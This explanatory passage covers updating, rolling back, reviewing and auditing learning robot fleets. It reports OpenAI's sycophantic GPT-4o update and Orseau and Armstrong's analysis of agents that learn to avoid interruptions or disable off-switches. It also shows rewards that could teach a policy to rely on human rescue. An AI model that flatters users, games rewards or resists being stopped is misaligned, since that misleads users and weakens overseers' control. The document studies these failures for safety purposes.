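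This favours releasing in steps. Running a version on five arms for an afternoon will show whether it drops everything. After that, the operator gains little by staying at five, because 30 arms supply evidence six times as fast. The calculation changes if some failures are much worse than others. If the operator stops at the first injury, a small release can prevent a second one on another arm during the hour it takes to react, though it can't prevent the first.

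The formula also shows the value of reacting quickly. If an automatic rule withdrew version 13 within a minute, an obvious regression on 100 arms would cause about 8 extra failures instead of 205. A later section discusses how often to update.

### Kinds of rollback and what sets them off

Rollback need not mean deleting the new version. Qin and colleagues distinguish three responses:

| Response | What happens to version 13 | When it might suit the warehouse |
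|---|---|---|
| Hard rollback | It loses control at once and version 12 returns | An arm hits someone, breaks a safety limit or starts dropping far more goods |
| Soft demotion | It leaves service but continues in simulation or shadow running | Retries or human takeovers rise and the engineers want to find out why |
| Profile demotion | It keeps control only in lower-risk settings | It works well in fenced areas but moves unpredictably near people |

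In one design, a monitor tracks the success rate, warnings about operating rules, anomalies and human interventions. When a measure crosses its threshold, the system can restrict the new version, refer the matter to a person or roll the version back.

After a new version had taken control, their rollback experiment added noise to the sensors, shifted the mix of objects, delayed the motors, or did all three. Over five runs of 48 attempts each, rollback restored a safe working state 79.6% of the time (the abstract gives 79.8%). About one attempt in five failed, even though the simulator can restore the arm's earlier state instantly. This is probably because the disturbances came from outside the new version, so the sensors were still noisy and the motors still delayed when the old version took over.

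Checking in advance whether a version could be removed seems to have made rollback more reliable. The group estimates that without this check, rollback would have succeeded only 58.3% of the time, though it again calculated this from recorded data.

### A detector that misses small losses

Deciding when performance has fallen enough to roll back is harder. Qin and colleagues tested one automatic rule in the two-arm simulation they also used for their acceptance test. They released every candidate, including the damaged ones, without running that test. The rule restored the previous version whenever average reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three iterations.

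The detector caught nine of the 12 damaged versions and never fired on an undamaged one. It caught every damaged version on three systems and none on the fourth, a difference that the overall detection rate of 75% hides. By the detector's own measure, the damage in the fourth system's run reduced reward by 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%, all within the tolerated band.

A follow-up test applied different amounts of damage to the final version from each run. With less damage, losses averaged at most 12.7% and the detector never fired. With more damage, losses averaged between 10.9% and 21.7% depending on the run, and the detector fired in five of 12 trials. The rule works as specified, so anyone who adopts it accepts that it won't flag losses below 15%.

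That is a large drop to ignore when a robot already performs well. If the warehouse applied the same rule to a success rate of 95%, version 13's rate could fall to 81% without triggering the rule. Failures would nearly quadruple, from 5% to 19% of orders.

The moving baseline can also miss a gradual decline. If performance drops by 7% at every iteration, the median of the last three values is the value from two iterations ago, and the current value is only 13.5% below it. The detector does not trigger, and after ten iterations less than half the original performance is left. A second comparison with a fixed reference would catch this, for the same reason that a fixed reference helps in the acceptance test.

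Rollback also saved little time. Performance recovered after an average of about 0.9 iterations with the detector on, and the average was the same with neither a detector nor an acceptance test, because the next round of training usually repaired the damage. In one of the 12 cases without either safeguard, reward hadn't recovered when the measurement ended. Both approaches let the damaged version into service first, and reward fell by an average of 17.6% with the detector and 14.5% without it. There was no such drop when the acceptance test screened candidates. Rollback is a poor substitute for testing because it can only limit harm that has already begun.

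### Tesla's withdrawal of a driver-assistance update

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent beta 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving software to customers in an early-access programme. On Sunday morning, drivers began reporting false collision warnings and unnecessary emergency braking, which can cause rear-end collisions.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, describes how the company responded. Within hours, it cancelled the update on cars that hadn't installed it. On the others, it turned off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored an earlier version, or did both. By Sunday evening, engineers had reproduced the fault and written a fix. They tested the fix overnight, began sending it out on Monday morning, and turned the two safety features back on in the cars that installed it.

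The filing lists 11,728 affected cars, 39 customer reports that were or might have been related, and no known crashes or injuries. The speed is impressive, and the early-access programme kept the fault from reaching Tesla's other customers. Nearly 12,000 cars is a large first step, but it is less clear whether a smaller one would have worked better. There was about one report for every 300 cars. At that rate, a first release to 100 cars would have had roughly a 70% chance of producing no reports in those two days. A small release would have needed automatic counts of sudden braking as well as drivers' complaints.

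The update broke communication between two onboard chips when a car woke from one of two standby modes, in which one chip sleeps. The networks that process video then ran irregularly and could produce false readings of other vehicles' speed, which led to the braking. A test that always starts with both chips awake would never trigger this fault. For the warehouse arm, a test for this kind of fault would be a cold start on Monday after a weekend in standby.

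Under Tesla's emergency measure, a car with emergency braking switched off would not have braked by itself for a real obstacle until the correction arrived. The lasting remedy was a new version rather than a return to the old one. Tesla reported in its first filing, dated 29 October, that all but 17 cars had installed the correction or a later version. The last of those 17 had it by 12 November. A fleet operator should expect a few machines to be offline during a rollback, and should stop them from starting work on the withdrawn version when they reconnect.

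### OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update

A language model update that OpenAI reversed in April 2025 shows how a regression can get through a limited release that seems to go well. The update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

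Before the launch, OpenAI had run automated evaluations and given the model to a small number of users, and both results looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and chose to trust the favourable numbers, which it later called the wrong decision.

More users in the trial would probably not have helped, because the trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. The training had used a similar signal, a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks weakened the influence of the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Neither signal reliably separated flattery from good answers. The warehouse would make the same mistake if it trained version 13 to drop fewer goods and then judged the limited release by the number of drops. An arm that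 squeezed everything harder would pass, and customers would complain about crushed goods a week later.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit it quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. That rollback took place in a data centre, so a robot operator should measure how long one takes in a warehouse before relying on it.

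The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately, and OpenAI suspects that the combination caused the problem. Rolling back the update removed all the changes. Smaller updates make it easier to find the harmful change and keep the rest, though each update needs its own tests.

### Restricting where a machine may work

Rolling back to an earlier version helps only if that version doesn't have the fault. In 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo dealt with two faults by limiting where and when its cars could drive.

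On 11 April one Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company's safety committee began meeting the next day and restricted freeway driving until it had put mitigations in place. The regulator, NHTSA (2026), reported 3,871 affected driving systems. According to a later version of Waymo's report, the software remedy began on 16 June, and every car capable of driverless operation had it by 29 June.

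In the other fault, described in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow down without stopping when it detected a lane too flooded to cross. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. All affected vehicles had these interim measures by 20 April, according to NHTSA (2026), while the full remedy was still in development.

These restrictions are the nearest real equivalent to profile demotion. They can take effect before anyone has found the cause, and the cars keep working elsewhere. But somebody has to draw the boundary correctly and decide when to lift the restriction. In November 2026, Waymo issued another recall, this time over closed freeway lanes and intersections where people direct the traffic. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California had barred the company's robotaxis from freeways earlier that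 month and that Waymo then suspended interstate driving nationwide. Closed freeway lanes were causing problems again less than five months after the June software had reached the whole driverless fleet.

### What a rollback cannot restore

Restoring version 12 puts back a set of numbers in a computer. It doesn't put the warehouse back as it was.

The most urgent difficulty is rolling back an arm in the middle of a movement. Suppose version 13 is holding a heavy box above a conveyor belt, in a grip that version 12 never uses, when the order to roll back arrives. Version 12 would take over in a situation it has never encountered. The switch itself can be very fast. Qin and colleagues cite a system that replaces control code inside a loop running 1,000 times a second without interrupting the loop. But a fast switch doesn't make version 12 any better at handling the box. They also point out that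 their simulator avoids the problem by instantly restoring the arm's earlier state, whereas a real arm may be touching something and needs a safe path back.

If nothing is urgent, the arm can finish its order before changing versions. Otherwise, the fallback controller should take over, lower the box or hold it still, and hand control to version 12 once the arm is in a familiar state. The update records also have to deal with the danger of a crash partway through the change.

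Rolling back to an earlier version doesn't repair broken goods or heal a broken finger. Physical damage can also affect how well the old version performs. If version 13 squeezed harder than version 12 for a month, it may have worn down the gripper pads, and version 12 would then have to work with pads that slip.

The environment may also have changed since the old version was trained, as Qin and colleagues note in their work on the rollback detector, so the restored parameters may no longer perform as well. For example, the warehouse may have stocked new goods or moved the bins closer together while version 13 was in service, after version 12 had passed its tests. As a precaution, the operator can leave a few arms on version 12 after the full release, or run version 12 in shadow, although a shadow run doesn't show what would have happened if the arm had carried out its actions. Either precaution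 gives the operator recent evidence about the version it might need to restore.

After a rollback, a fleet that learns from its own work will still have version 13's episodes in storage, and version 14 will train on them unless somebody removes them. In a fleet that shares its experience as quickly as AgiBot's, bad data can reach the central learner long before anyone notices bad behaviour. The operator needs to know which version produced each episode and be able to exclude a whole version's output. Discarding everything would be wasteful, since the engineers may need the failures to fix the next version, but they should choose deliberately which episodes to keep.

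The same applies to anything else the system has learned or stored. If the arm keeps written lessons, those written while version 13 was in service may be wrong for version 12. Statistics can also become outdated. In the rollback experiment, the software kept a record of each skill's best reward but didn't rebuild it after restoring an old version, so the skill could still be compared with a version no longer in use. A rollback should restore the weights, settings, memory and reference values together.

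People also adapt to a new version. If version 13 handled pouches well for six weeks, the staff who used to check the pouch bin have probably stopped. If the operator then rolls back for some other reason, the robot starts dropping pouches again and nobody is watching for it. Someone who has learned how close the arm comes on its way to the conveyor may stand in the wrong place when it returns to its old path. The operator therefore has to tell people about a rollback as it would about a new release, ideally before the arm starts moving again.

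## What human reviewers can and cannot judge

Someone at the warehouse had to approve version 13 before it controlled an arm. The value of that approval depends on what the person could check. An operator can ask a reviewer to approve the training data, the change, the test evidence, or the rule for approving later updates. The times below are rough estimates for the warehouse arm.

| What the reviewer approves | Knowledge needed | Time needed | What the review can miss |
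|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | How to do the job well | Hours for a sample, weeks for everything | What the network will learn from the data |
| The change itself | How engineers build and train the policy | About an hour for settings and training code | Nearly everything the new weights do |
| Test evidence | Statistics, and how goods and arms vary | An hour or two | Situations outside the tests |
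| The rule for later updates | All of the above, and which harms are tolerable | Weeks, but only once | Faults that nobody foresaw |

People who pack boxes for a living are probably the best reviewers of training data. They would notice a demonstration that crushes the corner of a carton, or an attempt labelled a success even though the pouch burst. But they would have to watch the recordings in real time, and one person would need about sixteen working weeks to get through the 652.5 hours of stored data behind the 16-robot experiment. Reviewers also cannot tell how training on the data will change a policy, and the corrections that ruined the stool-assembly policy may all have looked sensible.

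Reviewing the change itself works well for ordinary code. If an engineer raises the maximum grip force from 20 to 30 newtons, a reviewer can read the changed line, find every place where the program uses that number and work out the consequences. Retraining a network changes a vast number of weights by small amounts, and no single weight stands for grip force or for pouches. The effect of each weight depends on the others and on what the camera sees, so a reviewer can't learn how the robot holds a cup by reading them. There are also too many to read one by one. The part of the policy that Wang and colleagues update during online learning has about 300 million.

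Reviewers can't reliably judge an update's effect on behaviour from the overall size of the change, since a small change can alter behaviour in one rare situation and a large one can leave it almost the same. They can still review the training code, the settings and the list of parts the engineers meant to change. Software can then check that the parts meant to stay fixed are identical in the old and new versions.

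Reviewers usually make the best use of their time by examining the test evidence. A good reviewer would ask how many robot arms the trials used, whether the training team had seen the test bins, and whether anyone counted crushed goods as well as dropped ones.

Rules take the longest to review, and a mistake in one affects every later update. A reviewer who approved a rule that compares each candidate only with the current version would have allowed the gradual decline described earlier without ever seeing an update that looked bad.

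### One operator who watches, corrects and teaches

Sirius, an early system for robots that learn while they work, relied on one person for nearly all of this judgement (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022, *Robot Learning on the Job*). An operator watches a robot arm constantly and takes over when it makes a mistake or is about to. The takeovers become training data for later policies. While the robot works under one policy, a computer trains the next on all the data from earlier rounds, and the new policy replaces the old one when the round ends.

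Sirius sorts the recorded movements into four classes: initial demonstrations, human takeovers, the robot's own movements, and the robot's movements just before a takeover. Each movement then gets a weight:

weight = desired share of its class / actual share of its class

Human takeovers should make up half of the training, demonstrations should keep their original share, and robot movements just before a takeover should be left out. If the data consist of 10% demonstrations, 5% takeovers, 5% movements just before a takeover and 80% other robot movements, each takeover movement gets a weight of 50/5 = 10, each demonstration 1, each ordinary robot movement 40/80 = 0.5, and each movement just before a takeover 0. The policy then learns from the human's corrections without copying the robot movements that led to them.

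Liu's group tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two real ones, fitting gears onto shafts and packing coffee pods. After three rounds, Sirius had produced the best policy on all four, beating the leading earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the real arm. The real-arm results come from one training run per method and 32 trials of each policy. The group also found that Sirius could discard most of its data if it kept the attempts with the most takeovers. On one task, a policy trained on 500 such attempts was at least as good as one trained on more than 3,000, and it trained twice as fast.

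The operator had to make a smaller share of the movements each round, but still had to watch all the time. The group measured workload only by the share of takeovers. Someone who intervenes once an hour but can't look away is still working, and may react more slowly when they need to step in. Each task also had only one operator, so the results may reflect that person's skill and caution.

In Sirius, an operator who only watches is also approving the robot's movements, because any movement the operator doesn't stop stays in the training data. The system discards the 15 movements before a takeover, on the assumption that people react within about two seconds. If a tired operator takes four seconds, about 15 bad movements are kept as ordinary training data.

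Later systems shortened the time between a correction and its effect. In *SOP*, ten robots receive a new policy every 25 training steps, and operators' corrections immediately help train the next one. Three hours of this training raised the success rate of a partly trained policy from 57% to 80%, whereas 80 more hours of ordinary demonstrations raised it only from 58% to 61%. Corrections are so valuable because they address mistakes the robot actually makes. But in the tea-making task, Wang and colleagues found that training on corrections lowered the score from 0.64 to 0.60, and they suspect that people correct robots inconsistently.

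In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, success-or-failure labels replaced corrections, and these labels cannot record that the robot succeeded but dented a phone's box. Sirius had a pause between rounds when somebody could have reviewed the next policy, but the newer designs do not.

### Signing off every version

The number of approvals that individual sign-off would require is easy to estimate:

approvals per hour = 3,600 / (training steps between versions × seconds per step)

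Wang and colleagues send out a version every 50 steps but don't state how long a step takes. The 96-robot system seems to have needed about 2.5 seconds per step. At that pace, approving every version for Wang and colleagues' fleet would require about 29 approvals an hour, or 115 in a four-hour run. The rate would be 72 an hour if a step took one second and 14 if it took five. *SOP*, with half as many steps between versions, would need about 58 an hour at 2.5 seconds per step. The single robot in *Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training via Asynchronous Replay-Anchored Policy Improvement* (2026) gets a new policy even more often, after every five updates to its weights.

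If a careful review takes 20 minutes, the 29 reviews for each hour that the robots run would take almost ten hours, so the operator would need ten reviewers on duty. Watching all the new recordings would take fifteen reviewers, because the robots produced 60 hours of data in four hours.

Hiring more reviewers wouldn't solve the problem, because each version would produce far too few attempts to reveal a regression. The 16 robots completed 1,604 attempts in an eight-hour run, or about 200 an hour, which is about seven per version. Each version would also last only about two minutes, less time than it takes to make tea. A warehouse that proposes one candidate a week has none of these problems, and its reviewer can examine every candidate.

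### Rules, exceptions and samples

One person who needs 20 minutes per review can look at three of the 29 versions each hour. The other 26 have to pass under a rule that people approved beforehand, and the operator has to choose which three get reviewed.

Some of the versions a person reviews should be exceptions referred by the rule. Good reasons for referral include a test result close to the limit, a rise in corrections by the safety filter, or training data that come from a new site or mostly from one operator. If the rule refers 10% of versions, the reviewer spends 58 minutes of every hour on them. If it refers 5%, the reviewer has about half of each hour left.

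The reviewer should spend that half hour on a random sample of the versions that passed without referral, because a rule can refer only the kinds of problem its designers thought of. In a four-hour run, the sample would contain about six of 109 such versions. If five of the 109 were bad, the reviewer would have about a 25% chance of finding at least one, assuming they recognise any bad version in the sample. Sampling is therefore a poor way to stop a particular bad update, but it is much better for measuring how well the rule works. After 20 runs the reviewer would have examined 120 versions and found five or six bad ones, enough to show that the rule needs changing.

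When reviewers check only a sample of versions, a version may already be in service by the time a reviewer sees it. Reviewing by sample is therefore acceptable only where the safety envelope prevents serious harm in the meantime. Otherwise the operator has to release fewer versions.

### Helping people see how two versions differ

All of this assumes that reviewers can recognise a worse policy. Watching separate recordings of versions 12 and 13 may not be enough, since the two could behave alike in every scene that the reviewer happens to see. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, tested a method that shows people only the moments when two policies disagree. Applied to the warehouse arm, it would work like this:

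1. Version 12 controls a simulated arm, and at every step the software also asks version 13 for its choice.
2. When the choices differ, the software lets version 13 continue by itself for a few steps, records the result and rewinds.
3. The software ranks the disagreements by how far apart the two versions end up and shows the top five as clips, with both versions on screen.
4. The whole procedure runs again with the roles reversed, because the version in control determines which situations come up.

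The ranking in step 3 uses the policies' own estimates:

importance = | V(where version 12 ends up) − V(where version 13 ends up) |

V is the sum of the two policies' ratings of how promising a situation is. A disagreement ranks high if both policies rate one outcome as good and the other as bad.

In the first experiment, 74 people compared pairs of agents that played the video game Frogger. The best agent averaged 110,000 points, and the other two averaged 55,000 and 50,000. People who saw separate highlights of each agent struggled to pick the better one, even when it scored twice as much. One highlight showed the best agent hopping back and forth between logs, and some people concluded it was indecisive. People who saw the disagreements did significantly better on all three pairs.

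The second experiment was less conclusive. Forty-five people had to identify how simulated cars differed in driving style, such as keeping their distance or preferring the right-hand lane. Disagreement clips were clearly better than separate highlights for one pair of cars, mainly because one car's highlights happened to show it only in the right-hand lane. They were no better for the other pair.

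These studies used simple games and paid volunteers, and the Frogger agents differed far more than two successive robot policies usually would. The ranking can also miss failures that training didn't penalise. If neither version was penalised for crushing goods, neither will score a crushed pouch as a bad outcome, and the clip will probably not reach the top five. A warehouse should therefore also rank disagreements by measures that the policies didn't learn from, such as grip force or distance from people.

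Newer work supports the same conclusion but doesn't compare two versions of one policy. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports that people answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with a summary designed to show how a team of agents cooperates, compared with 3.1 when they compared separate diagrams. They took about as long either way. *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes a user study of written summaries in which participants also saw videos of the agent described and of two unrelated agents. An operator could check its own release notes in a similar way. The notes are too vague if staff can't use them to tell which of three videos shows version 13.

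The best summary also depends on the reader. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) found that people work out a policy from examples in different ways in different contexts, and that examples chosen to suit their way of reasoning can help them predict what the policy will do. Clips that suit a control engineer may not suit a shift supervisor.

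In Amitai and Amir's study, people's accuracy differed between the two methods but their confidence didn't measurably differ, so a reviewer who signs off can feel sure even after a poor review. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it enough, probably makes this worse, because a file that opens with "acceptance test passed" contains a recommendation. OpenAI trusted good test numbers over its expert testers' unease when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. This is consistent with automation bias, but a single case can't separate that from other pressures to launch. One easy precaution is to have reviewers write down their own judgement from the clips before they see the test result.

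### What a policy learns from being stopped

Human intervention can also change what a policy learns, in ways that make later oversight less reliable. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), explain the problem with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors, for a reward of 0.6, or fetch boxes from outside, for a reward of 1. It rains half the time. When the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it in, and it earns nothing. Ignoring the time it takes to go outside, the average rewards are:

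fetching without shutdowns = 1

fetching with shutdowns = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

The robot is supposed to fetch boxes, but after enough shutdowns it learns to stay indoors and sort instead. The number of interventions then falls to zero, which a manager could easily mistake for progress. Similarly, if staff often stop the warehouse arm while it reaches for pouches, and every stop counts as a failed attempt, the arm may learn to leave pouches in the bin.

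Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour rather than as part of the task. They call a learner *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, it comes to choose the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether a learner has this property depends on how it estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s. Two classic algorithms move that estimate towards different targets:

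Q-learning: r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), over every action a′ available next

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the robot actually takes next

As in the fleet's training target, r is the reward, s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount. Let γ = 1 and treat the shutdown as a forced action worth 0. Going outside gives no reward by itself, but once outside, the robot can carry in a box for a reward of 1.

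Q-learning's value of going outside = 0 + max(1, 0) = 1

Sarsa's value of going outside = 0 + (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.5

Sorting is worth 0.6, so the Q-learning robot goes outside and the Sarsa robot stays inside. Q-learning is *off-policy*, which means it can learn the value of the best behaviour while the robot does something else, including what a person forces it to do. Sarsa is *on-policy* and learns the value of what actually happens, including interruptions. A small change to Sarsa fixes this by calculating its target after an interruption with the action the policy would have chosen instead of the forced one.

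The proof for Q-learning has conditions that a working robot can't meet. It assumes a finite set of situations and requires the robot to visit each one infinitely often, and it guarantees good behaviour only in the limit. It also requires the stop button to fail sometimes during learning, so that the robot can still explore. Under one schedule in the paper, the button may fail on one press in ten after 100 visits to a situation, and on one in a hundred after 10,000. Operators shouldn't accept such failures in an emergency stop. A button that always works and is outside the policy's control is safer, even though the robot then learns less about the situations in which people press it.

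Orseau and Armstrong's result also does not cover most modern robot policies. They leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) classes one such family, policy-gradient methods, as not safely interruptible, like Sarsa, though a simple modification sometimes helps. It also describes a test world in which an agent can step on a button that disables its off-switch. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that people can make any policy interruptible while it runs; the difficulty is in what the next version learns from the interruptions.

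### Learning to rely on rescue

When the operator finishes the job instead of ending the attempt, the policy may learn to repeat its mistake rather than avoid it. In Wang and colleagues' system, an attempt that a person rescued earns the same reward as one that the robot completed alone. If the robot fumbles a cup and a person saves the tea, the whole attempt is rewarded as a success, including the fumble.

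Suppose a careful grip takes 15 seconds longer than a fast one, and operators rescue nine out of ten failures. The estimated values below use that system's discount and exclude rescue time.

| | Careful grip | Fast grip |
|---|---|---|
| Success without help | 90% | 60% |
| Estimated value without rescues | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Success with rescues | 99% | 96% |
| Estimated value with rescues | 0.95 | 0.96 |

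The fast grip looks slightly better when the data include rescues, although it fails four times as often. Wang and colleagues don't report such behaviour, and their frozen reference policy would work against it, but the reward doesn't discourage it.

Sirius mostly avoids this problem by dropping the movements before each takeover. The problem could easily arise with one of the rival methods in the same study. Liu and colleagues gave that method a reward of 1 for finishing the task, 0.25 for each step under human control and −0.25 for each step just before a takeover. At the robot's usual pace, ten seconds of human control would earn about 19 points, and the steps before the takeover would lose about 4, before discounting. A takeover would therefore be worth far more than finishing the task. The method performed poorly, though Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning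 values from such data.

An operator can guard against both problems by testing candidates without help and counting a rescued attempt as a failure. The operator should always report the number of interventions beside the number of tasks the robot attempted, refused or abandoned. If interventions halve because the arm has stopped picking up pouches, the task counts will show it.

### When approval becomes a formality

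Sceptics object that reviewers will come to approve updates without examining them, and that their sign-off will then mainly give the company somebody to blame. Most candidate updates are fine. If one in a hundred is bad, a reviewer who approves them all without opening a file will be right 99% of the time. Approving is also easier, because a refusal delays a useful update and needs an explanation.

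The objection is right about the way many companies would probably practise review. The best reply is to change the reviewer's job in ways that an outsider can check. The operator should name the grounds for refusal in advance, for example that the tests used too few arms, that nobody measured crushed goods, or that nobody has rehearsed the rollback. A reviewer who finds one of these can refuse version 13 without having to win an argument about whether it seems good.

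The reviewer also needs the authority to stop a release. If the reviewer rejects the update or runs out of time, version 12 should stay in service, and a manager under pressure to ship orders shouldn't be able to put the update into service alone.

The operator can measure how well reviewers detect regressions by slipping deliberately worsened candidate policies into the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. The release system must block these candidates even if a reviewer approves them. The test should also include some harmless candidates, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted regression.

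Measuring how often a reviewer catches regressions takes a fair number of trials. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted regressions has an observed detection rate of 70%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Even a reviewer who catches all 20 could still miss almost one in seven regressions over the long run.

When an operator plants faulty versions to test its reviewers, the choice of faults matters as much as the number. Adding heavy noise to the weights produces versions that an automatic test would reject. It is more useful to plant versions that would pass that test, such as one that never drops a pouch because it squeezes too hard, or one that was trained on the test bins. If reviewers can't catch faults like these, the operator shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard, and should improve the tests or release fewer versions.

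## Records of what changed and which version acted

Suppose a reviewer approves version 13, it is deployed on five robot arms, and a week later one of them pins a packer's hand against a bin. To find out whether the update caused the accident, investigators depend on the *audit record*, a lasting record of what changed, on what evidence, who approved it and which version acted when.

Some of the necessary records are like those kept by an aircraft's flight recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a draft standard for a device or program that securely stores a robot's sensor readings, motor commands and control decisions. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the use of such a recorder in a staged accident with a wearable robot. Volunteers acted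 out the accident, and others interviewed the person involved and the witnesses and compared their accounts with the recorder's data to work out what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again.

For a machine that learns, the answer to "why" may lie in a training recording from months earlier, which no flight recorder would contain. The operator therefore also needs a record of each version. An invented one for version 13 might look like this:

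| Question | Entry for version 13 |
|---|---|
| Which version is this? | Weights with fingerprint 9c41…e7, replacing version 12 (5d02…a8) |
| What data produced it? | Data set 31, frozen on 2 September: 3,900 earlier picks and 260 recordings of dropped pouches with corrections |
| What code and settings? | Training code 8f3b, maximum grip force 20 N, safety layer 4, no stored text lessons |
| What tests did it pass? | 1,437 of 1,500 picks succeeded, against 1,421 of 1,500 for version 12 (permitted loss: 2 points). No crushed goods in 1,500 picks (limit: 1 in 500) |
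| Who approved it? | Proposed by P. Hale, training. Approved by A. Novak, operations, 14 September, 08:50, under release rule 6 |
| Where has it acted? | Arms 7, 23, 41, 66 and 90, from 09:30 on 14 September |
| What is the way back? | Version 12 with its own settings, rehearsed on 11 September |

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from the contents of a file. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. A version number alone does not reliably identify the file, because somebody could fix a small fault and save the new file under the old number.

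A separate log covers the arm's actions. For each command, it must record the time, the arm, the order, the policy's fingerprint, the sensor inputs, the movement the policy proposed, the movement the motors carried out and what was controlling the arm. If the fallback controller or a human operator was moving the arm when it hit the packer, version 13 may have had nothing to do with the accident.

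The 96-robot system in *Learning from Fleet Experience* does part of this. Each reply from its cloud servers carries the policy version and the robot's station, process, episode and step. Robots on the same task can run different versions at the same time, so the version is needed to tell which policy acted. The system is less helpful after an accident, because each robot holds its recording until a person labels the episode. If the robot's software fails before then, the unfinished recording is lost. The training process loses at most one episode, but it may be the one investigators need.

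### Replaying a decision and blaming an update

To replay a decision, investigators run the stored weights on the stored inputs and check whether they produce the same command. Many robot policies build each movement from random noise, so the log has to include the random numbers or the seed that generated them. A cloud server that handles several robots' requests together may also round results slightly differently between batches, so investigators should expect a close match, not an exact one. The log should also keep the original command.

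Software agents raise a similar problem. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) argues in *NovaFabric* that ordinary logs are incomplete, can be altered, and cannot be rerun. The proposed recorder seals each run and replays it with stand-ins for the outside tools. No recorder could fully replay a run of the arm, because a replay can reproduce the command to close the gripper but not the way the pouch slipped.

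Knowing that version 13 was in control doesn't show that the update caused the accident. Investigators can give version 12 the same inputs, and if it chooses the same movement, the update probably made no difference at that moment. But version 13 may have moved the arm several steps earlier into a dangerous position that version 12 would have avoided. A better test is to find the first step where the two versions choose different movements, then simulate what happens from there with version 12 in control.

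For harms that happen often enough to count, the operator can also compare rates:

share due to the update = (rate with version 13 − rate with version 12) / rate with version 13

If version 12 crushes 2 items in 10,000 and version 13 crushes 5, the update accounts for (5 − 2)/5 = 60% of version 13's crushes. The true share is higher if version 13 also avoids some crushes that version 12 would have caused. The calculation assumes that both versions did comparable work under the same conditions. A single hand injury gives no rate to compare, so investigators have to rely on replay and physical evidence.

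### When the record and the machine disagree

Rollback, human review and audit all depend on an accurate record of which version is running. If the record lists version 12 while a robot arm runs version 13, investigators will replay the wrong network. Engineers will also store version 13's episodes under version 12's name, so a later attempt to remove version 13's data from training will miss them.

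In *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) describe two ways this can happen. In the first, version 13 is in control on a trial basis when the program that calculates its success rate crashes, because another program has stopped including the time zone in its timestamps. The update software marks the release as failed, but nothing removes version 13. In the second, the software tries to restore version 12 and the attempt crashes, but the record shows a completed rollback.

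Web services often leave a half-finished release running while somebody investigates, because an outage would usually cost more. Qin and Luan's group argue that a robot needs the opposite default, since a half-installed grasping skill can move an arm wrongly while the operator is still deciding what to do. Their method has five steps:

1. Before anything changes, the software notes which version is in control and prepares a routine that can restore it.
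2. Version 13 takes control provisionally. The record does not yet list it as promoted.
3. A deadline starts to run. By then, the software must either promote version 13 or remove it.
4. If an error occurs or the time runs out, the software runs the stored routine to bring back version 12.
5. Only then does the software write the final entry: "promoted" if the trial succeeded, "rolled back" if version 12 returned, or "failed" if the routine broke down. After a "failed" entry, a person has to check which version the arm is running.

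The method is audit-first in the sense that the machine has to conform to the record, even though the entry is written last. Until the record contains the word "promoted", version 12 is the official version, and the software must try to return the arm to that version. The entry is written after the attempt because nobody knows beforehand whether the return will work. An earlier entry would be a prediction, and the crashed rollback shows how such a prediction can be wrong.

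The same rule covers successful trials. If version 13 does well but the software can't write the "promoted" entry, version 12 comes back.

### A test with 1,200 planted errors

Qin and colleagues planted errors at 12 points in their update software. They ran each case 50 times with the full method and 50 times without the step that restores the old version.

| Where the error occurred | Record and machine agreed, with the method | Record and machine agreed, without it | Version left running by the method |
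|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating the success rate | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 | Old |
| Restoring the old version | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 | New |
| Writing the record | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 | Old |
| Total | 600 of 600 | 200 of 600 | |

The totals are hard to interpret. Without the method, all 600 trials ended with the new version running and the record showing "failed", but the scoring counted this as agreement only where an attempt to restore the old version would have failed anyway. Recoveries are a more useful comparison. The method restored the old version in 400 trials, and the other software never did. In the remaining 200, the method left the new version in control and correctly recorded that the rollback had failed, so the record agreed with the machine even though the old version was not restored.

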